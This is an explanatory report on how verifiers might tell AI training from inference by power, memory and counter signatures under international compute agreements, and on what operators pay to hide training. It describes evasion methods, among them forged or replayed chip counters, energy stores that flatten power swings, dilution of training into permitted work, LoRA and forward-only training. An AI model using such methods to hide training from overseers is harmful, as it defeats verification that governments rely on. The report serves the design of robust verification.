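# Physical signatures of AI training and what it costs to hide them

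## What training and inference do on a chip, and who needs to tell them apart

A physical signature of AI training is a measurable effect, such as a pattern of power draw or memory traffic, that chips produce while training a model. Training sets a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Inference uses existing weights to compute an answer to a question from a person or a program. The same chips can do either job, and switching takes only a change of software.

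Several proposed agreements on AI would restrict training but allow inference. Enforcing one requires a verifier, an outside party that checks what a data centre is running. The data centre's operator may want to hide training, so the verifier cannot rely on what the operator reports. The verifier could instead measure physical signatures such as power draw, which reveals very little about a company's weights, data or customers. How useful these signatures are depends on whether training can run without producing them and on what an operator loses by suppressing them.

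### Arithmetic units and memory

The chips discussed here are accelerators, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs) from Nvidia. The parts that matter here are a large array of arithmetic units, which multiply and add grids of numbers, and the high-bandwidth memory beside them, which holds the weights and other data the computation needs. Data must move from the memory to the arithmetic units to be processed, and the results move back.

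Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, has 80 gigabytes of this memory. The chip can move about 3.35 terabytes per second in or out of the memory and perform roughly 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second, or about 300 operations for every byte moved. A computation that does far fewer operations per byte leaves the arithmetic units idle while data arrives. The largest models do not fit on one accelerator, so operators join many of them with fast network links.

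### One training step

A training run repeats the same step many thousands of times. For a language model, each step starts with a batch of text, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words) and divided among the chips.

In the forward pass, the chips run the batch through the model's layers in order. Each layer multiplies its input by a grid of weights, applies some simple functions and passes the result to the next layer. The last layer produces a probability for every possible next token. The chips then compare those probabilities with the actual next token to compute the loss, a single number for how wrong the model was. The intermediate results, called activations, normally stay in memory because the next phase uses them.

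The backward pass goes through the layers from last to first. At each layer, the chips compute a gradient for every weight being trained, which is how much the loss would change if that weight changed slightly. They also pass an error signal back to the preceding layer, which is why the computation has to run in this order.

The optimizer update then writes new values to the weights. In the simplest version, the new weight is the old weight minus η times the gradient, where η is a small number called the learning rate. Most large runs use a more elaborate rule. Adam, a common optimizer, keeps two running averages for every weight, one of its gradient and one of the gradient squared, and uses both to set the size of the change. These averages, together with the high-precision copies of the weights that many training programs keep, make up the optimizer state, which must be kept from one step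 to the next.

When many chips each process a different part of the batch, they have to combine their gradients before the update so that their copies of the model stay identical. Training therefore puts heavy traffic on the network as well as the memory.

### One request to a language model

Inference runs only forward passes. According to a study quoted in the notes page *training vs inference*, each request also involves only one or a few samples, so inference needs less computing power and fewer network links than training. A request to a language model has two phases, which load the chip very differently.

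During prefill, the model processes all the prompt's tokens together at each layer, so the chip can fetch a weight from memory once and use it for hundreds or thousands of tokens. The model also stores some results for each token, known as keys and values, in a key-value cache so it can generate text later without reprocessing earlier tokens.

During decode, the model writes its answer one token at a time. Each token depends on the one before it, so each needs its own forward pass through the weights. For a model with 8 billion two-byte weights, an H100 needs about 5 milliseconds to read the 16 gigabytes of weights from memory, but only about 16 microseconds to do the roughly 16 billion operations for a single token. Operators recover some of the idle compute time by decoding for many users at once, so that each reading of the weights produces a token for every user.

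The difference affects power draw. The same quoted study found that power spikes at the start of each inference and is steadier afterwards. The difference also affects what manufacturers build. On 1 December 2026, Nvidia and the chip company Cerebras announced that they would run prefill on Nvidia's GB300 and decode on Cerebras's CS-3, according to Voltgrid News' *Cerebras-NVIDIA Collaboration* (2026).

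Prefill, unlike decode, pushes a large block of tokens through the layers together, much as the forward pass of training does. A verifier's test that separates training from decode may therefore still confuse training with prefill.

### Who wants the distinction

The EU AI Act already presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and it places extra duties on the model's provider (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025, *Training Compute Thresholds*). Enforcement of such thresholds relies on companies' own reports. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang attribute this reliance to the lack of any technical method for verifying training. They propose using zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic technique for proving a statement without revealing the data behind it.

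Self-reporting would be a weak basis for a treaty between rivals. In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save snapshots of the weights in their memory, which inspectors could later compare with a developer's records of its training runs. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, considered how the United States and China might each check that the other was not conducting a large training run. They outline a process of locating the chips, ruling out sites that could not support such a run, and accounting for the rest. A data centre would keep a register of its work, and the verifier would re-run a sample of it on machines that both sides trust. The data centre would then show that too few unexplained chip-hours remained for a violation.

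Scher and Thiergart also considered sorting workloads by outside measurements such as power consumption. They judged this "likely difficult" against a well-resourced state, though more feasible if the verifier had temporary access to the code and could collect correctly labelled examples. They were more optimistic about limiting network capacity. A group of 128 chips, for example, would keep its fast internal links but have only a low-capacity connection to the outside, which could carry the text of questions and answers but not gradients.

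The proposals have since become more ambitious. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would cap the size of training runs while leaving current AI applications in use. AI 2040's *Plan A*, published in July 2026 by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, describes a world that delays superintelligence until 2040. Under that plan, American auditors could inspect the sites holding at least 98.5% of China's chips, and China would have the same access in return. The monitoring technology would take one to two years to get ready, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*.

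*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools for pacing AI development. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes a first step that doesn't require a treaty, in which companies regularly report how they divide their computing power between research and serving customers, and outside auditors check the reports.

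Inference can be part of training, which is a problem for these reports and for every rule of this type. In reinforcement learning, a model generates many attempts at a task, a grader scores them, and the optimizer adjusts the weights to favour the better ones. Generating the attempts (known as rollouts) is ordinary prefill and decode. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) list rollouts under internal inference, and they count internal inference used to build more capable models as capabilities research. In their illustrative company, capabilities research takes 64% of the computing power and customers get 19%. Ord (2025) argues in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* that the effects of growing inference depend on whether it serves users or feeds training within the laboratory.

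No physical signature can settle that, because a chip does the same work for a rollout as for a customer's request. At most, a signature can reveal the backward pass and the update, which still have to happen somewhere. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* suggests that inspectors also monitor how much computing power goes to internal inference, and a rule meant to slow reinforcement learning would probably need something similar.

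### Whether to verify inference first

Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* gives the claim that certain chips are "only being used for inference and not training" as an example of one worth proving. People who work on verification disagree about how much of the field's effort should go into proving that claim.

Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, describes two kinds of verification. Inference-only verification would establish that the monitored chips do nothing except run permitted models. The verifier might recompute a sample of the outputs, and would also need some way to account for computation the operator had not declared. Training verification would check that training stays within agreed limits. Lui considers it technically harder, but it would allow some training to continue.

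AI 2040 recommends starting with inference-only verification and adding verified training later. A commenter on *a system overview for near term low trust ии compute* favours the same order, with audits of finished models until training verification is ready. Lui says work on the inference-only approach should continue, but warns against staking most of the field's technical and political effort on it.

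The case for haste is that a pause without verification tools would be very expensive. David (in Somerville) (2026), in *Recent work on AI workload verification*, who writes as a non-expert, expects that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down, and that verification is what would let them start up again. But inference-only verification is some way from ready too. The author of *can governments quickly and cheaply slow ai training* would be confident that it slowed training substantially only if it met at least one of these conditions:

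- The chips prove that known work or known data accounts for more than 95% of their computation.
- The verifier wipes their memory every few minutes, so that a hidden training run keeps losing its progress.
- Recomputing outputs cuts the capacity for smuggling information out in them to below 0.01%.

The author knew of no prototype that had reached any of these levels.

Physical signatures fall under what Lui describes as accounting for undeclared computation. If an agreement bans training at a site, a single reliable sign of a backward pass is evidence of a violation. If the agreement allows training up to a cap, the verifier has to measure how much training took place, because the same sign could come from permitted training. This is a reason to expect signatures to help more with an inference-only regime than with a capped one.

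### Two kinds of evader

How reliable a signature is depends on who is trying to hide it. A cloud tenant, who rents chips from the company that owns them, chooses the software and can slow it down, rearrange it or mix it with other work, but cannot touch the machines or the meters. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) concluded that cloud companies can probably distinguish large-scale training from inference, and estimate how much computing the training used, with information they mostly already have. The paper left open whether these methods would withstand deliberate evasion.

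An operator who owns the hardware can do everything a tenant can and much more, such as alter the chip's built-in software, the wiring, the cooling and any sensor within reach. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* takes as its hardest case two hostile states with the world's most advanced cyberattack capabilities. Even then, its ideal is only that any evasion large enough to matter is very likely to be caught, and that the monitoring does not make the site less secure.

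Heim and colleagues note that some leading AI firms run their own data centres or have exclusive partnerships with data centre operators. In these cases, a method for telling training from inference that catches only deception by customers would depend on the honesty of an operator with a stake in the result.

### Three places to measure

The nearest place to measure is the chip itself. Accelerators keep counters, which are readings of their own activity, memory use, power and temperature, and Nvidia supplies a software library called NVML for collecting them. Counters take almost no effort to read and give more detail than any outside instrument, but they reach the verifier through software that the operator controls. In Manifund's *adversarially robust workload classification using hardware sensors*, a researcher who had built a classifier on NVML readings warns that an evader could insert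 false readings that make training look like inference. The project therefore puts the sensors outside the chip.

A sensor on the power cable can record the current a single GPU draws many times a second, and no software on the GPU can change the record. But the sensor measures only current, so the verifier has to infer everything else from how the current changes over time. An operator who owns the building could also interfere with the sensor, so the verifier would have to seal or monitor it.

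Measuring at the facility meter, where electricity enters the site, is the least intrusive option for the operator because nobody has to go near the computers. The meter records the site's total electricity use, including cooling and perhaps thousands of unrelated jobs. A very large training run may still stand out because its chips compute and exchange gradients in step, while customers' requests arrive at scattered times and their power use tends to average out. A small run in a busy data centre does not stand out this way.

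## When a sign of training is necessary, and how to price hiding it

An operator can hide training in two ways, and both usually cost something. It can train by a method that does not produce the signature, or it can let the chips produce the signature and keep it from reaching the verifier.

### Three grades of signature

Signatures differ in why training produces them. A necessary signature follows from changing weights by gradients, so every practical training method produces it. A contingent signature comes from a common engineering choice that has a workable replacement. An incidental signature comes from habit or default settings, and an operator can remove it almost for free. To grade a signature, a verifier has to find out whether any training method avoids it and, if so, what that method costs.

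Every training method must store changed numbers, because a model whose numbers never change has learned nothing. But an operator can store far fewer changed numbers by using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. It is less clear whether the backward pass is necessary. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, treat it as a physical constraint, because it takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass and each operation uses energy. But some methods estimate gradients from forward passes alone, so the backward pass is necessary only if those methods are too inefficient to be practical for the models that an agreement covers.

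How much network traffic training needs depends on the algorithm. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* notes that training with the algorithms of 2025 needs much more bandwidth than inference. Other algorithms might need less. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, warn that better decentralised training could make large runs feasible across deliberately restricted links. Scher and Thiergart favour such restrictions but also expect progress in distributed training to weaken them.

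Growth in memory use at the start of a run is incidental to training. Training programs often claim memory as they need it, and an early version of Rahman and Tajdari's classifier used this growth to detect training. One of their evasion programs then reserved the memory in advance, which removed the sign without changing how the model learned. The researchers responded by measuring how much memory use changed in the first 30 seconds and how soon it levelled off.

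A classifier that learns from examples will use signs of any grade, so high accuracy on undisguised work is a poor guide to how hard it is to fool. Rahman and Tajdari's first classifier, which learned only from undisguised work, averaged 97.6% accuracy on ordinary workloads that were new to it, but recognised only 6% of the training when an evader varied how busy the chip was.

### The case for detection

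The argument for catching hidden training by its physical signs has four premises, and all of them have to hold:

1. Training needs some operation X.
2. X leaves a physical trace Y.
3. The verifier can measure Y and trust the reading.
4. Removing Y costs more than the operator will pay.

The evidence that training needs X comes mostly from methods that people developed when nobody had a reason to avoid X. A ban on training would give operators that reason. A new method could then avoid a signature that had looked necessary, so the verifier would have to keep testing whether training needs X.

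**Does X leave a distinctive trace?** Different computations can produce the same reading. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, describe a chip's power draw as

P = r × F + P₀

where F is the number of operations per second, r is the energy each operation takes, and P₀ is the power used for everything else. The meter records only P. The operator can change r through the number format, the values it multiplies and the chip's voltage, so many cheap operations can draw the same power as a few expensive ones.

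This gives an operator a way to hide work behind declared work. It runs the declared work as cheaply as possible and spends the saved energy on something else. Suppose that declared work fills a share h of the machine's capacity, and that the verifier knows only that each declared operation takes between r_low and r_high. If each hidden operation takes r_hidden, the saved energy allows hidden work of up to

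h × (r_high − r_low) / r_hidden

as a share of the machine's capacity, plus some allowance for uncertainty about P₀. With h at 0.5, a declared cost between 1.0 and 1.4 units and a hidden cost of 0.8, the hidden share could reach 0.25. More declared work gives more cover, until the machine has no spare time left.

On Nvidia's A100 chips, the meter readings could not rule out hidden work of up to 1.16 times the machine's capacity. The figure can exceed one because hidden work may use a faster number format than declared work. It fell to 0.059 under the tightest restrictions, which included letting the verifier re-run the declared work under known operating conditions. These limits apply to total energy over a period. Moment-to-moment changes in power carry more information, though a pattern in them can also have more than one cause.

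*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji et al., 2026) points out that an operator can forge or suppress a GPU's counters. An operator could also replay readings from permitted work while training runs, and *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) notes that no improvement to the classifier would help against that. Rahman and Tajdari accept the objection, and their results against an operator who owns the hardware depend on chips that protect the counters from tampering, sign the readings and check that the monitoring software is genuine.

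A sensor outside the chip avoids this problem, but Gargiulo and Kulp expect it would probably need continuous on-site monitoring. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that suspicion alone could also make mutual verification fail, if states think subversion is likely enough. They might then demand full visibility into every workload, or give up the economic benefits of inference by switching off their chips and letting inspectors from rival states confirm that they are off.

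**Does removing Y cost too much?** An operator may be able to remove the trace, Y, while keeping the operation that causes it. For example, the power draw of a large training run rises and falls about once a second. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes how an energy store between the chips and the meter could discharge while the chips compute and recharge while they communicate. The training would run as before, but the meter would record a flat load. The verifier could respond by metering the store or the chips' side of it. So even when the operation is necessary, the verifier must separately estimate the cost of hiding its trace.

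### Signs that also appear in permitted work

A sign of training is necessary if every training run produces it, so the absence of a necessary sign rules out training at the site. Finding the sign proves training only if nothing else produces it. Electricity use, for example, is necessary but doesn't prove training, because other equipment in the building uses electricity too.

The overlap with permitted work can be large. Rahman and Tajdari tested 286 non-training set-ups on an H100. In 101 of them, the arithmetic intensity (operations per byte moved to or from memory) fell within the range they had measured for training. At the facility meter, a group of servers running only prefill may show a cycle like that of training.

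Even a sign that closely tracks the computation may not prove that a model learned anything. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) ran training but discarded every update. The detector flagged the whole run, just as it flagged real training.

An operator could produce such signs on purpose. If permitted work set off the alarm every day, inspectors might start to ignore it and then miss real training. Kimpson and colleagues leave deliberate decoys out of their facility study, reasoning that an operator gains nothing by faking evidence of what it is hiding. That is reasonable for a single alarm but less convincing over months of monitoring.

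False alarms matter most when training is rare. On undisguised work, Rahman and Tajdari's classifier recognised 98.9% of training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of everything else. At those rates, if a verifier checked 10,000 samples and 100 of them came from training, the classifier would flag about 99 of the 100 and about 303 samples of permitted work, so only about a quarter of its alarms would be right. The verifier could wait for several alarms in a row before acting, or raise the threshold and miss more training.

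Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly under nuclear safeguards, which starts an investigation and may turn out to have an innocent explanation. Kimpson's method also does not assume that training needs some operation X. The verifier records the current while the chips do declared work, and later flags anything that looks different. This requires the operator to declare every kind of work it does, and the verifier to make sure that no training takes place during the recording. Harmless work that the operator forgot to declare also sets off the alarm.

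### What hiding costs

**Lost throughput** is the easiest price to measure. Gargiulo and Kulp define the loss as

p = 1 − (training tokens per second in disguise ÷ training tokens per second normally)

An operator that loses a fraction p of its throughput needs 1/(1 − p) times as many chips, or as much time, to process the same tokens. That factor is 1.33 for a 25% loss, 2 for a 50% loss, and 3.3 for a 70% loss. The disguises that Gargiulo and Kulp evaluated reduce throughput by 28% to 69%.

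Some researchers report the extra time per token instead, which makes the same loss look larger. In their facility study, Kimpson and colleagues report 159% extra time per token, meaning that each token takes 2.59 times as long. By Gargiulo and Kulp's measure, that is a loss of 61%.

An operator can obscure the rhythm of training by greatly varying how much data goes into each update, but the model may then learn less per token. In the facility study, this did not reduce throughput, but a small language model needed 93% to 267% more computation to reach the same loss, partly because very large batches bring diminishing returns.

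The two overheads multiply. If a disguise loses a fraction p of throughput and also requires a fraction e more tokens, the operator needs (1 + e)/(1 − p) times the original chips or time. For example, losing 25% of throughput and needing 50% more tokens doubles the chips or time required.

**Limits on what the model can learn** are harder to express as extra chips or time. LoRA leaves a smaller trace because it updates few parameters, but this restricts how training can change the model, and extra chips may not make up for it. An operator teaching an existing model a narrow skill may lose little, while one training a new model from scratch would probably lose far more. How much an operator loses by hiding training this way therefore depends on which kind of training the agreement is meant to prevent.

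Extra equipment can hide a sign of training without slowing the training or affecting what the model learns. An energy store needs electronics that can handle the full swing in power, wears out from charging and discharging at every training step, and wastes some energy each time. But data centres may install such equipment anyway to protect the electricity grid from the swings. The additional cost of hiding would then be small, and the equipment would not look suspicious.

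### The arithmetic of dilution

Dilution mixes training with permitted work. An operator that gives training a share s of its machine time needs 1/s times the chips or time, so a 10% share requires ten times the chips or time. The formula is the same as for lost throughput, with s in place of 1 − p, but the remaining machine time may still earn money, for instance by serving customers. For a company with a large inference business, the main drawback of dilution may be delay.

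Shavit (2023) estimated in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* that a training run of about 10^25 operations would take 115,000 H100-days if the chips ran at their full rated speed. Real runs are slower, so the times below are minimums.

| Share of machine time used for training | Time with 10,000 H100s | Time with 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 11.5 days | 1.2 days |
| 10% | 115 days | 11.5 days |
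| 1% | 3.2 years | 115 days |

Rahman and Tajdari conclude that dilution is not economically viable at frontier scale. Whether that holds depends on how large the run is compared with the operator's stock of chips. An operator with 100,000 H100s could finish the run in the table in under four months using 1% of their machine time. A projected run about 13 times larger would take four years at the same share.

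Dilution also spreads the same amount of training over more machine time. Suppose a verifier checks brief samples at random and recognises any sample that contains training. An operator that halves the share of training doubles the length of the run, so the verifier can expect to catch just as many samples. Shavit found something similar for random inspections of chips. An operator could use fewer chips by stretching a run over a longer period, but this improved its chance of escaping detection by less than 5% because inspectors would sample each chip more often.

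Dilution works better against a detector that averages over a period containing both training and other work, because the trace of training shrinks as training takes up less of that period. In Gargiulo and Kulp's hardest case, the optimizer update took up only about 1% of each recording and barely moved the averages. They recovered most of the missed runs by searching for the single brief dip in current that the update causes.

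### Why the same price may deter a company and not a state

An operator has a reason to hide training if

V > C + q × L

where V is what the hidden model is worth to it, C is the cost of hiding, q is the chance of being caught and L is the loss if that happens. Shavit assumes an operator that will break the rules only if it can still appear compliant, which amounts to a large L. But V and L can differ greatly between a company and a state.

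Suppose a training run would cost $1 billion in the open and hiding it takes 3.3 times the resources. The extra $2.3 billion could wipe out the profit a company expects from the model, and regulators can add civil and criminal penalties. A government that expects a lasting military advantage may consider the same sum well worth paying. It has no regulator above it, and it may already own the chips.

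However, a state cannot always buy more chips to compensate. If an agreement limits how many it has, the same factor turns a 100-day run into a 330-day run, unless the state diverts chips from declared work. That delay could use up much of the advantage it hoped to gain.

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) set out to design verification that works even against states determined to hide violations. They combine security features in the chips, devices outside them, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence. A high suppression cost can help these other methods even if a state is willing to accept it. A run that needs three times the chips leaves more machines to account for, and one that lasts three times as long gives the people who know about it more time to talk.

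## The arithmetic of the backward pass

For each token, training a model takes about three times as many arithmetic operations as running it. The extra work comes from the backward pass, which performs two more matrix multiplications at every layer. One of these combines all the tokens in a batch into a single matrix the size of the layer's weights. Ordinary inference never computes this matrix.

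### Three products per layer

Take a layer with *a* inputs and *b* outputs. Its weights form a grid W with *a* rows and *b* columns. If the chip processes *m* tokens together, their inputs form a grid X with *m* rows and *a* columns, and the forward pass computes

Y = XW

Each entry of Y takes *a* multiplications and about as many additions. Y has *m* × *b* entries, so the whole product takes about 2*mab* operations. The layer has *ab* weights, so this is two operations per weight per token.

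The backward pass brings the layer a grid dY, which holds how much the loss would change if each entry of Y changed slightly. From dY, the chain rule of calculus gives two results:

dX = dY Wᵀ

dW = Xᵀ dY

The ᵀ means that rows and columns swap places. The input gradient, dX, is the error signal for the preceding layer. The weight gradient, dW, is what the optimizer uses to change this layer's weights. NVIDIA's *Linear/Fully-Connected Layers User's Guide* sets out the dimensions of the three products, which use the same three numbers in different roles:

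| Product | Adds up over | Size of the result | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward, Y = XW | inputs (*a*) | *m* × *b* | 2*mab* |
| Input gradient, dX = dY Wᵀ | outputs (*b*) | *m* × *a* | 2*mab* |
| Weight gradient, dW = Xᵀ dY | tokens (*m*) | *a* × *b* | 2*mab* |

For a model with N weights, the forward pass therefore takes about 2N operations per token and the backward pass about 4N, so training takes about 6N. A model with 70 billion weights needs about 1.4×10^11 operations to run one token forward and 4.2×10^11 to train on it. Its training would cross the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations after about 24 trillion tokens.

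The rule ignores the work attention does to compare tokens with one another, which grows with the length of the text. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, estimates this work at T/8D of the rest, where T is the number of tokens in the text and D is the width of the model. For a model 8,192 wide, it is an eighth of the rest at 8,192 tokens and equals the rest at about 65,000. The threefold ratio still holds, because attention also takes twice as much work backward as forward. In mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token, N counts only the weights in use.

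The research group Epoch AI estimates that the backward pass takes one to three times as many operations as the forward pass, depending on the type of layer, the batch size and the depth of the network. The first layer, for example, has a ratio of one because no earlier layer needs an error signal from it. In a deep language model trained on large batches, the ratio is close to two, though programs that recompute activations to save memory can add as many as 2N more operations.

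### The product that inference does not need

Computing the input gradient is a poor sign of training because it closely resembles a forward pass. Both multiply a matrix with one row per token by the layer's weights, and the dimensions are the same when the layer has as many outputs as inputs.

The weight gradient is different because the chip sums it over every token in the batch. Each token contributes the input *x_i* times the error *dy_j* to the gradient of the weight that connects input *i* to output *j*. The summed gradient has the same dimensions whether the batch holds a hundred tokens or a million. Inference keeps the tokens' results separate because each user needs their own answer. Attention combines information from many tokens, but it still produces a separate result for each one.

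LoRA avoids most of this product, because it needs weight gradients only for the two narrow grids it trains beside W. *LoRA Without Regret*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, counts the operations for a layer with *n* inputs and *n* outputs, and added grids of width *r*. LoRA takes 2*n*² + 6*nr* multiply-and-add steps per token, compared with 3*n*² for full training. With *n* at 8,192 and *r* at 16, that is 67% of the work of full training, or about twice the work of a forward pass instead of three times.

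Thinking Machines also found that LoRA matched full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets. In reinforcement learning it did so even with *r* at 1, because each attempt at a task gives the model very little information. LoRA fell behind when the dataset held more information than the added weights could store, as when training a new model from scratch. A weight gradient the size of the whole model is therefore hard to avoid in pretraining, unless the operator can do without a backward pass, but easy to avoid in much of the training that follows.

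### Whether a monitor could see the product

A monitor that could list every matrix multiplication on a chip, with its dimensions and the source of its inputs, could pick out weight gradients. Existing monitors record much less. Rahman and Tajdari read nine of the chip's counters once a second, and none of them gives the dimensions of a matrix multiplication. In a layer with 8,192 inputs and outputs, one multiplication for a batch of 4,096 tokens takes about 5.5×10^11 operations, or 0.55 milliseconds on an H100 at full speed. A one-second reading could therefore cover about 1,800 of them.

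Nvidia's Nsight Compute tool can read more detailed counters for each operation separately, but it slows the program being measured. Rahman and Tajdari report that it adds 1,200% to 5,300% to the running time, so an hour's work would take between 13 and 54 hours. A verifier could perhaps use it on short samples but not all the time.

A sensor on the power cable is fast enough to follow single matrix products. Kimpson recorded a GPU's current about 200,000 times a second, which would give about 110 readings during the product above. But the three products in a layer take the same number of operations, so they would probably take about the same time and be hard to tell apart by duration. Their dimensions would not always distinguish them either. If the batch in this example held 8,192 tokens, all three products would have the same dimensions, and so would the corresponding product in a prefill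 of 8,192 tokens.

The order of the products is not fixed either. The preceding layer needs the input gradient to begin its own backward pass, but nothing needs the weight gradient until the optimizer update. *Zero Bubble Pipeline Parallelism* (Qi, Wan and colleagues, 2024) used this freedom to speed up training in which each chip holds a few of the model's layers. Chips in such a system often sit idle while they wait for one another. Postponing weight gradients to fill these gaps raised throughput by up to 23% over a standard schedule. A verifier that looked for the two gradient products side by side could therefore miss training even when the operator had rearranged them only for speed.

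### Three times the energy per token

The threefold ratio might still be useful to a monitor that sees only the total amount of work. Rahman and Tajdari argue that training takes three times as much energy as inference for the same number of tokens. If so, an evader could move its energy use around or train less, but could not make training and inference use the same energy per token without giving up the weight updates.

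An energy reading does not show how many tokens were processed. Suppose an operator trains on one million tokens and tells the verifier that it processed three million tokens of customers' prompts. Both take about 6N million operations. If each operation takes the same energy, the meter records the same total, and the ratio gives the verifier no reason to doubt the operator. The verifier can still use the ratio to calculate the maximum number of tokens the operator could have trained on with that energy. This may help to enforce a cap on training, but it cannot show whether any training took place.

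The ratio also compares numbers of operations, and energy use does not follow those closely. On A100 chips, Kimpson and colleagues found that the energy per operation varied by a factor of 13.5 with the number format and by 1.88 with the values the chip multiplied. Both figures are extremes, because large models seldom use the widest format for most of their arithmetic, and the values that used the least energy were all zeros, and multiplying zeros does no useful work. Still, an operator that trained in a format that used less energy than the verifier expected could offset part of the threefold difference.

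Decode causes a larger problem because most of its energy does not go into arithmetic. *The Cost of Context* (2026) describes decode as drawing less power than prefill, but over many steps. *A Systematic Characterization of LLM Inference on GPUs* (2025) measured about 1.72 joules for each additional token generated, while reading the prompt added very little to the total.

A decode token can therefore take more energy than a training token. Suppose an H100 trains a model with 8 billion weights at 40% of its rated speed and draws 700 watts. Each token requires 4.8×10^10 operations, which take 0.12 milliseconds and use about 0.08 joules. To generate one token for a single user, the same chip spends about 5 milliseconds reading the weights. Even at 300 watts, that uses 1.5 joules, about 18 times as much as a training token. If each read of the weights served 32 users and nothing else changed,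 the energy per generated token would fall to about 0.05 joules, less than for a training token.

The threefold figure therefore holds for a comparison with prefill in the same number format and under similar conditions, but not for inference in general. Rahman and Tajdari also cite measurements from Microsoft's data centres, where inference drew less power than training, but power is energy per second, so these measurements are weak evidence about energy per token. Their classifier depends less on the argument than they suggest. In the two-stage version they propose for deployment, the stage that separates training from inference uses the shape and rhythm of the readings rather than absolute power levels, partly because an evader could imitate the levels.

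### Information that would rescue the argument

If the verifier had token counts, it could compare them with the measured energy. Suppose the operator declares ten million prompt tokens, but the meter records enough energy for thirteen million. The excess could have been used to train on about one million tokens, and the operator would have to explain it.

For decode, the verifier would also need to know how the operator served its users. Niu, Sencer and colleagues (2026), in *The Token-Energy Law of LLM Decode*, model the energy per generated token as

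e = c + α × M/B + β × K(L + 1) + γ × t

Here M is the size of the weights in bytes, B is the number of tokens that share each read of the weights, K is the size of the key-value cache for one token, L is the number of earlier tokens, and t is the time per generated token. The researchers fit the other four numbers separately for each model and type of hardware. Doubling B halves the weight traffic per token, but longer conversations add cache traffic that users cannot share.

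With three models on two generations of Nvidia hardware, the formula predicted average energy to within 3.73% in settings not used to fit it. That is accurate enough to expose a large excess. But an error of that size, in the same direction across a site of 10,000 chips, would equal the energy use of about 370 of them. The formula also takes the measured time, t, as an input. An operator that trained between decoding steps would increase t and therefore the predicted energy, so the verifier would need its own estimate of how long the declared work should take.

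**Evidence for the counts** matters because an operator with something to hide would overstate them. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording everything that enters and leaves a cluster of AI chips, as raw evidence of how the operator uses the chips. Such a record could show whether the declared prompts and answers existed. It would help less with tokens that never leave the cluster, such as hidden reasoning or reinforcement learning rollouts, and an operator could invent many of those.

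Re-running declared work would let the verifier measure the energy that work uses instead of relying on a general figure. Kimpson and colleagues found that energy per operation differed by only 2% to 3% between A100s of the same model. In their analysis, re-running cut the hidden work that a meter could not rule out from 1.16 times the machine's capacity to 0.34 times. But the verifier must know the clock speed of the operator's chips during the original run, because a chip at a higher clock speed usually needs a higher voltage and more energy per operation. Without the clock speed, the limit stays at about 1 times the machine's capacity, and the researchers know of no ready-to-use method for observing it.

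**A full account of the chips' capacity** would remove the need to infer training from energy. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes "compute accounting", in which a developer proves what each of its workloads was and shows that their operations add up to the total capacity of its data centres. Decode makes this harder, because a chip decoding for one user performs less than 1% of its rated operations. An account of operations alone would therefore show an enormous gap even for an honest developer. The verifier would also have to count chip time and establish that the arithmetic units were idle while the chip waited for its memory.

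Declarations can also help without counting tokens. Kimpson's detector flags departures from recordings of declared work. It uses neither the current's overall level nor a token count, so an operator could not evade it by inflating the count.

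## Training with little or no backpropagation

An operator can train a model without backpropagation by shifting its weights slightly, running the model forward to see whether the loss rose or fell, and then moving the weights in the direction that lowers the loss. Researchers have fine-tuned existing models with billions of weights this way, sometimes about as well as with backpropagation. Pretraining, which builds a model from scratch, is much harder without backpropagation and has so far worked only for very small models.

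### Learning from forward passes

Zeroth-order methods use only the value of the loss and never compute its gradient directly. The simplest draws a random direction *u*, which is one random number for every weight. The chip runs the same batch twice, once with the weights θ shifted a small distance ε along *u* and once with them shifted the same distance the other way. The two losses give the slope along *u*:

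c = [L(θ + εu) − L(θ − εu)] / 2ε

The update then moves the weights against the slope, by an amount that depends on the learning rate η:

new θ = θ − η × c × u

If ε is 0.001 and the two losses are 2.301 and 2.299, then *c* is 1. The loss rises along *u*, so the update moves the weights in the opposite direction.

*Fine-Tuning Language Models with Just Forward Passes* (Malladi, Gao et al., 2023) applied this rule to language models under the name MeZO. MeZO regenerates *u* from a random seed each time it is needed, so training takes no more memory than inference. For a model with N weights, a step takes about 4N operations per token, compared with 6N for ordinary training, so any extra computation comes from needing more steps.

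*Gradients without Backpropagation* (Baydin, Pearlmutter and colleagues, 2022) proposed forward gradients, which need one forward run instead of two. The chip computes a derivative alongside each intermediate result, which gives the exact slope along the random direction *u*. But each run still gives the slope along only one random direction.

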